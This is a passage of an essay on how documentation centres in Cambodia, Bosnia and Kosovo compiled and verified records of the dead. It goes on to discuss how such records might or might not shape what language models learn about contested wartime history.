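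Centres in Phnom Penh, Sarajevo and Belgrade started from different records. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge had left extensive files. Bosnia had many incomplete lists of the dead and a widely quoted total about twice as high as the later count. In Kosovo, researchers started collecting evidence during the war.

### Khmer Rouge files for a future court

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. In 1994 the historian Ben Kiernan used a $500,000 grant from the US State Department to set up a programme at Yale University to document their crimes, as he explains in *Bringing the Khmer Rouge to Justice*. In January 1995 the programme opened the Documentation Center of Cambodia, or DC-Cam, in Phnom Penh. According to DC-Cam's *Our History*, the centre's mandate came from a US law, the Cambodian Genocide Justice Act of 1994, and the centre became independent of Yale in 1997.

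No court was trying the regime's leaders at the time. In POV's *Documenting Year Zero*, Kiernan says the programme set out to gather all surviving documents and make them available to victims and to any court willing to prosecute. A UN-backed tribunal began work in 2006. The centre supplied much of the documentary evidence for the tribunal, which convicted three people, including the head of the regime's main secret prison. Anyone who had waited until 2006 to start collecting would have found fewer papers and living witnesses.

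The main check on an archive of original papers is where each paper came from and who has kept it since. According to the Center for Research Libraries, the files of the regime's secret police turned up in Cambodia's Interior Ministry in 1996, and DC-Cam held them temporarily. In 1998 the centre and Yale's library began a project to copy them. They had planned to digitise the files but soon gave up because the power supply was unreliable and the scanners and computers were outdated. Much of the archive was free to read online by the time its director described it in *The Documentation Center of Cambodia* (Chhang, 2009).

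Putting files like these online as plain text could mislead a language model, because they include prisoners' confessions to spying and sabotage that interrogators obtained by torture. As with Jamaica's plantation records, a model would learn the words more readily than what a historian infers from them, so the files need accompanying text that explains what they are.

The archive did not automatically change what Cambodians knew. The National Endowment for Democracy's *NED Grantee Receives Human Rights Award for Transitional Justice in Cambodia* describes young people who thought their relatives were exaggerating, or who could not believe that the genocide had happened. From 2004 the endowment, an American grant-maker, helped DC-Cam develop teaching materials for schools, which had taught little about the period.

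### Names instead of estimates in Bosnia

For years, the usual estimate for the war of 1992 to 1995 in Bosnia was 200,000 dead. The Research and Documentation Center in Sarajevo, led by Mirsad Tokača, tried to replace the estimate with a list of names. The centre had grown out of a wartime state commission on war crimes. The Norwegian and Swiss embassies sponsored the list, and they and Tokača invited Patrick Ball, one of the statisticians behind the Peruvian estimate, to assess it. *The Bosnian Book of Dead* (Ball, Tabeau and Verwimp, 2007) reports the assessment he made with two colleagues.

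The centre's staff started in 2003 from existing computerised lists, then added names from press reports, government records and more than 7,000 witnesses. They also visited 366 cemeteries. By July 2006 they had 246,736 entries and had approved 96,895 of them as records of different people. Most of the rest were duplicates. Counting every entry would have overstated the number of dead by a factor of about two and a half.

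The evaluators compared 50 randomly chosen approved records with the documents in the centre's archive. They looked for 21 details about each person. On average, the database had 17.3 of these details, and only 0.2 were wrong. Across the whole database, the evaluators found at least 1,060 duplicates that the centre had missed.

IWPR's *Bosnia's Book of the Dead* reported 97,207 names when the centre presented its results in 2007. The four-volume printed edition of 2013 lists 95,940, according to Hina's *Book on Bosnian war victims presented*. In the Humanitarian Law Center's *‘Bosnian Book of the Dead’ Published* (2013), Tokača hopes the list will stop politicians' "number games". The list covers the dead of every ethnic group, and the evaluators found that the quality of the records hardly differed between groups.

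Ball and colleagues nevertheless warned that the total is a minimum. The list also leaves some of the most disputed questions unanswered. It omits the responsible military formation for 85 per cent of the deaths, so it is much better evidence of the scale of the killing than of who did it. About 60 per cent of the people on it are recorded as soldiers or police, which is probably too many. Some families may have registered a dead relative as a soldier to claim benefits, or buried a civilian among the defenders as an honour. A language model that learned the 60 per cent figure would repeat any bias these practices introduced.

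### Two independent sources for each death in Kosovo

The Humanitarian Law Center, which Nataša Kandić founded in Belgrade, began collecting evidence in Kosovo in 1998, when Serbian and Yugoslav forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army. Its office in Pristina later became a separate organisation, and the two share the Kosovo Memory Book, a database of people who died or disappeared in connection with the war from 1998 to 2000, including soldiers, police and civilians on all sides. Each side usually keeps its own records, so a Serbian organisation that records Albanian deaths is an exception.

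According to *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (Krüger and Ball, 2014), a name can be added only if at least two independent sources connect the death to the war, unless there is a court judgment. Two relatives from the same family count as one source, and so do two reports if one is based on the other. A typical victim has eight source documents. The database stores each source's account separately from the researchers' conclusions, so a later reader can check the decision.

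By November 2014 the researchers had investigated 18,001 people and confirmed 13,517 as victims of the war. They had ruled out 2,881 others, of whom 1,308 had turned out to be alive. The remaining 1,603 were unconfirmed.

To look for missing deaths, Krüger and Ball compared the database with ten other lists. Foreign interviewers had spelled Albanian and Serbian names in many ways, and one party's list had swapped days and months, so that a killing on 12 April appeared under 4 December. Software could not match 814 records from the OSCE, a European security organisation. When the evaluators checked 200 of these by hand, they matched 111. The centre's staff then matched 12 of a sample of 15 from the rest. At those rates, about 70 of the OSCE records would remain unmatched, but the three left over from the sample were so vague that they may well describe people already in the database under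 other spellings.

The unconfirmed cases were also unlikely to add many victims. When the researchers investigated 36 of them, they found two new victims, 17 people whose deaths had nothing to do with the war, and 17 who were already on the list. At that rate, all 1,603 cases would add about 90 victims, and the 2014 list would still be more than 99 per cent complete. Spagat (2014) agreed in *Evaluation of the Database KMB* that the list was likely to include virtually all the deaths. In Peru, by contrast, nearly two thirds of the estimated dead were not on any list when the truth commission reported.

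The Humanitarian Law Center commissioned both evaluations, though their methods are open to inspection. Several of the comparison lists came from interviews with ethnic Albanian refugees, so they were a good test of whether the centre had missed Albanian victims but a poorer test of whether it had missed Serbs and Roma.

Another way to look for selective collecting is to compare the people the researchers interviewed with those they recorded as victims. The first column below comes from the Humanitarian Law Center's *Kosovo Memory Book* (2011), a page with figures up to February 2013. The second uses 2014 victim counts from the RECOM Reconciliation Network, which campaigns for a regional truth commission.

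| Group | Share of 9,852 witness statements | Share of 13,517 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Albanians | 79% | 80% |
| Serbs | 16% | 16% |
| Others | 5% | 4% |

The shares are almost identical, so there is no sign that the researchers neglected Serb witnesses. The comparison is partly circular, however, because researchers who never hear of a death can't interview the family.

### From a witness statement to training text

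Records of a killing can take years to become public. In February 2003 a Serb named Ranko Tepavac told UN investigators and Kosovo's police that he knew of the killing of 23 Albanian civilians near the village of Kalludër e Vogël, or Mala Kaludra, in April 1999, and of their secret burial. He made the statement in Serbian, and an Albanian-language newspaper published it ten years later. The Humanitarian Law Center's *Verification of Information about the Mass Grave in Kalludër e Vogël/Mala Kaludra* (2026) set out the history in English in July 2026, days after the authorities had started to dig. Until the newspaper published the statement, a web crawler could not have found it, although two institutions had it on file.

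Most records face similar delays. Someone has to scan the paper, and the first attempt in Phnom Penh failed at this step. Software or a typist then has to turn the image into text, and a text model cannot read a scanned page of handwriting until then. A fifth of the 30,009 documents behind the 2014 Kosovo list are photographs.

Language is also an obstacle, since only 3 per cent of the Kosovo documents are in English alone and 40 per cent are in Albanian alone. Staff can enter most details in English, Albanian, Serbian or Croatian, so someone who reads only English can use the database but may not be able to read the statements behind it.

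Licences can also keep text out of a corpus. HRDAG publishes the Krüger and Ball evaluation under a Creative Commons licence that allows copying with credit but excludes commercial use. A company that respects that condition might leave the evaluation out, and so might the builders of an open corpus who want only text that anyone can use.

The three centres have put different material online. DC-Cam has made much of its archive free, but a scan doesn't necessarily include searchable text. The Sarajevo centre released names and ethnic origins electronically before it printed the book. The Kosovo list has been online since 2014 in English, Albanian and Serbian. The fuller accounts are in book form, starting with a volume of 2,046 narratives about people who died or disappeared in 1998. A narrative is probably more useful for training than a row in a table, because it names the victim, the place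 and the event in one passage.

Tables copied without their documentation can add false facts. In the Kosovo database, 706 unconfirmed victims have the date 1 January 1999, which the researchers used when they knew only the year. The Bosnian list has an implausible number of births on the first and eleventh of the month for a similar reason. A model cannot distinguish these dates from accurate ones using the table alone.

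Crawlers generally follow links and do not fill in search forms, so they may miss records that a database shows only after someone types a name. A centre could solve this by giving each victim an ordinary page with a permanent address.

Recent projects are trying to make such archives easier to search. Open Knowledge Foundation's *How to digitise a physical archive to work strategically with AI* (2026) describes a plan for AVANCSO, a centre with records of social and indigenous movements during decades of war in Central America. The anthropologist Alejandro Flores Aguilar is working out how to preserve the collection, possibly with AI, and the plan must address security and who controls the data. Ingleton's *Building a shared future for human rights documentation* describes a wider effort by human rights and technology experts to connect many organisations' archives. Both projects could improve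 search tools before they affect pretraining, because a search tool can use a document as soon as someone indexes it.

### One list among thousands of articles

Even a perfect list of the dead may have little effect on a pretrained model if nobody repeats it. Suppose 5,000 articles give Bosnia's death toll as 200,000 and a centre publishes one document with a lower count. A model that matches these frequencies would give the lower count a probability of 0.02 per cent. If 1,000 other documents repeat it, the probability rises to 17 per cent, but a model that always picks the most likely answer would still produce 200,000. To change that answer, journalists, courts and encyclopaedias would have to use the new count, and the old articles would remain online even after they did.

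Careful centres are also at a disadvantage because they keep correcting their totals. The Sarajevo centre's count was 96,895 in 2006, 97,207 in 2007 and 95,940 in 2013. The Kosovo list had 13,517 names in 2014 and has 13,625 now, according to the Humanitarian Law Center's *Kosovo Memory Book*. Each revision is good practice, but it can divide a language model's probability among several nearly equal numbers while a round wartime figure stays the same. Centres could reduce this problem by always giving a stable rounded figure, such as "nearly 100,000", beside the exact one.

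Bekim Blakaj of the Humanitarian Law Center Kosovo says in Kosovo Online's *Blakaj* that his organisation documented the deaths of Roma during and after the war, but that very little is written about them and they have almost no monuments. Since the deaths were documented, the gap comes from the later stages that Trouillot described, when people choose which stories to tell.

Errors can also spread when others reuse a documentation centre's data. According to the Humanitarian Law Center's *Response to Inaccurate Claims by Shkëlzen Gashi*, the organisers of an exhibition on massacres in Kosovo misunderstood the centre's data and presented 48 detainees killed at Dubrava as "armed persons". If newspapers repeated the exhibition's version more often than the correction, a model could learn the error from text that cites a reliable database.

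Unlike national totals, thousands of individual deaths may have no source except a victim list. The list then has no rival accounts, but a single mention is usually too little for a model to memorize. If the Humanitarian Law Center published a page in three languages for each of the 13,625 people it lists, it would add 40,875 pages to the web, but only three per person. The total would be about the same as the number of English-language Pravda articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

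A search tool needs just one of those pages, if the search finds it and the model uses it. Documentation centres can therefore fill data voids with checked material before a propaganda network does, and their work can be valuable long before it changes any model's training. Ball and colleagues recommended the Bosnian list to court investigators as a source of leads, and to experts preparing analysis and testimony for trials. They also cautioned that some records may be less reliable, because the centre had not required standard documents to support informants' accounts. Historians and journalists can also use the list for leads, and their writing may eventually supply the repetition that pretraining requires.

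### Testimony that nobody can withdraw

The people who gave statements in Kosovo were helping to document a death, and few could have expected a company to train a language model on their words. Some may still fear the people they accused, and a detailed statement can identify the witness even without a name. If a witness changes their mind, a centre can take the statement off its website, but nobody can reliably remove it from a model already trained on it.

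This is the central worry in the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), which advises libraries and archives on requests from AI developers. It calls training "a disposition decision, not an access decision", meaning that an archive that agrees to training gives its material away rather than lending it. It also warns that training cuts the link between a piece of knowledge and its source. A University of Virginia protocol goes further and rules out any use of archival material by an AI system that cannot cite it. A search tool can comply by linking to the document, but a model that answers from memory generally can't, so the rule would keep most archives out of pretraining.

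Archivists disagree about whether such rules are wise. *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (2026), a post to a discussion group on digital collections, sides with Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, who calls control over AI's use of collections a "false promise". If strict rules lead documentation centres to withhold their text while ministries and propaganda networks publish freely, the centres, which have the best reasons for caution, will have the least influence on what models learn about contested history.

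A centre could release part of its archive. It could publish the names of the dead and short accounts by its own staff, keep the witness statements closed, and ask witnesses separately about publication, search and model training. DC-Cam did something similar for its schools project when it listed survivors who were willing to talk to younger Cambodians. Partial release protects living witnesses better than open release does, though victims who have died cannot consent to being named and their relatives may object.

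### Donors and governments

Centres that depend on grants may end up collecting what their donors want to know. DC-Cam's mandate, taken from American law, covers Khmer Rouge crimes between 1975 and 1979, so it leaves out the American bombing of Cambodia, which ended in 1973. Such a choice of dates can shape the record without anyone altering a document. Outside money can also protect a centre from its own government, which may have the most to hide. Having several donors with different interests is probably safer than having one.

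State funding has the opposite risk, as Kosovo's newest list illustrates. In July 2026 the Institute for Crimes Committed During the War in Kosovo, a state body, published the first official count, the *Preliminary List of Persons Killed, Persons Forcibly Disappeared and Persons Who Died* (2026). It has 13,227 names and draws partly on the Humanitarian Law Center's data. Different officials enter, verify and approve each case. When sources conflict, the officials examine the evidence instead of accepting the version that most sources give, as frequency matching would.

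The politics around the list are less even-handed. Albin Kurti, the acting prime minister, called the report "institutional evidence of the high price of the freedom we enjoy together", as Prishtina Insight reports in *Kosovo Unveils First Official Figures of Wartime Victims* (2026). Kosovo's acting president wants the institute to document massacres, torture, mass graves and other damage "caused by Serbia" next, according to Koha's *Haxhiu*. The institute has also begun recording survivors' memories of ten massacres. Its annual report, *Raporti vjetor i punes* (2026), limits that project to the war period, which would leave out the killings of Serbs and Roma that continued after June 1999.

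The list does include deaths up to the end of 2000, so the government was not simply counting its own dead. It has 398 fewer names than the Humanitarian Law Center's list, and different rules and unfinished checks could explain the whole gap. The institute excluded more than 267 cases, mainly people who were killed outside Kosovo or whose deaths had no documented direct link to the war, and was still checking another 178. Since both organisations publish names, an outsider can compare the lists person by person and ask why someone is on one but not the other.
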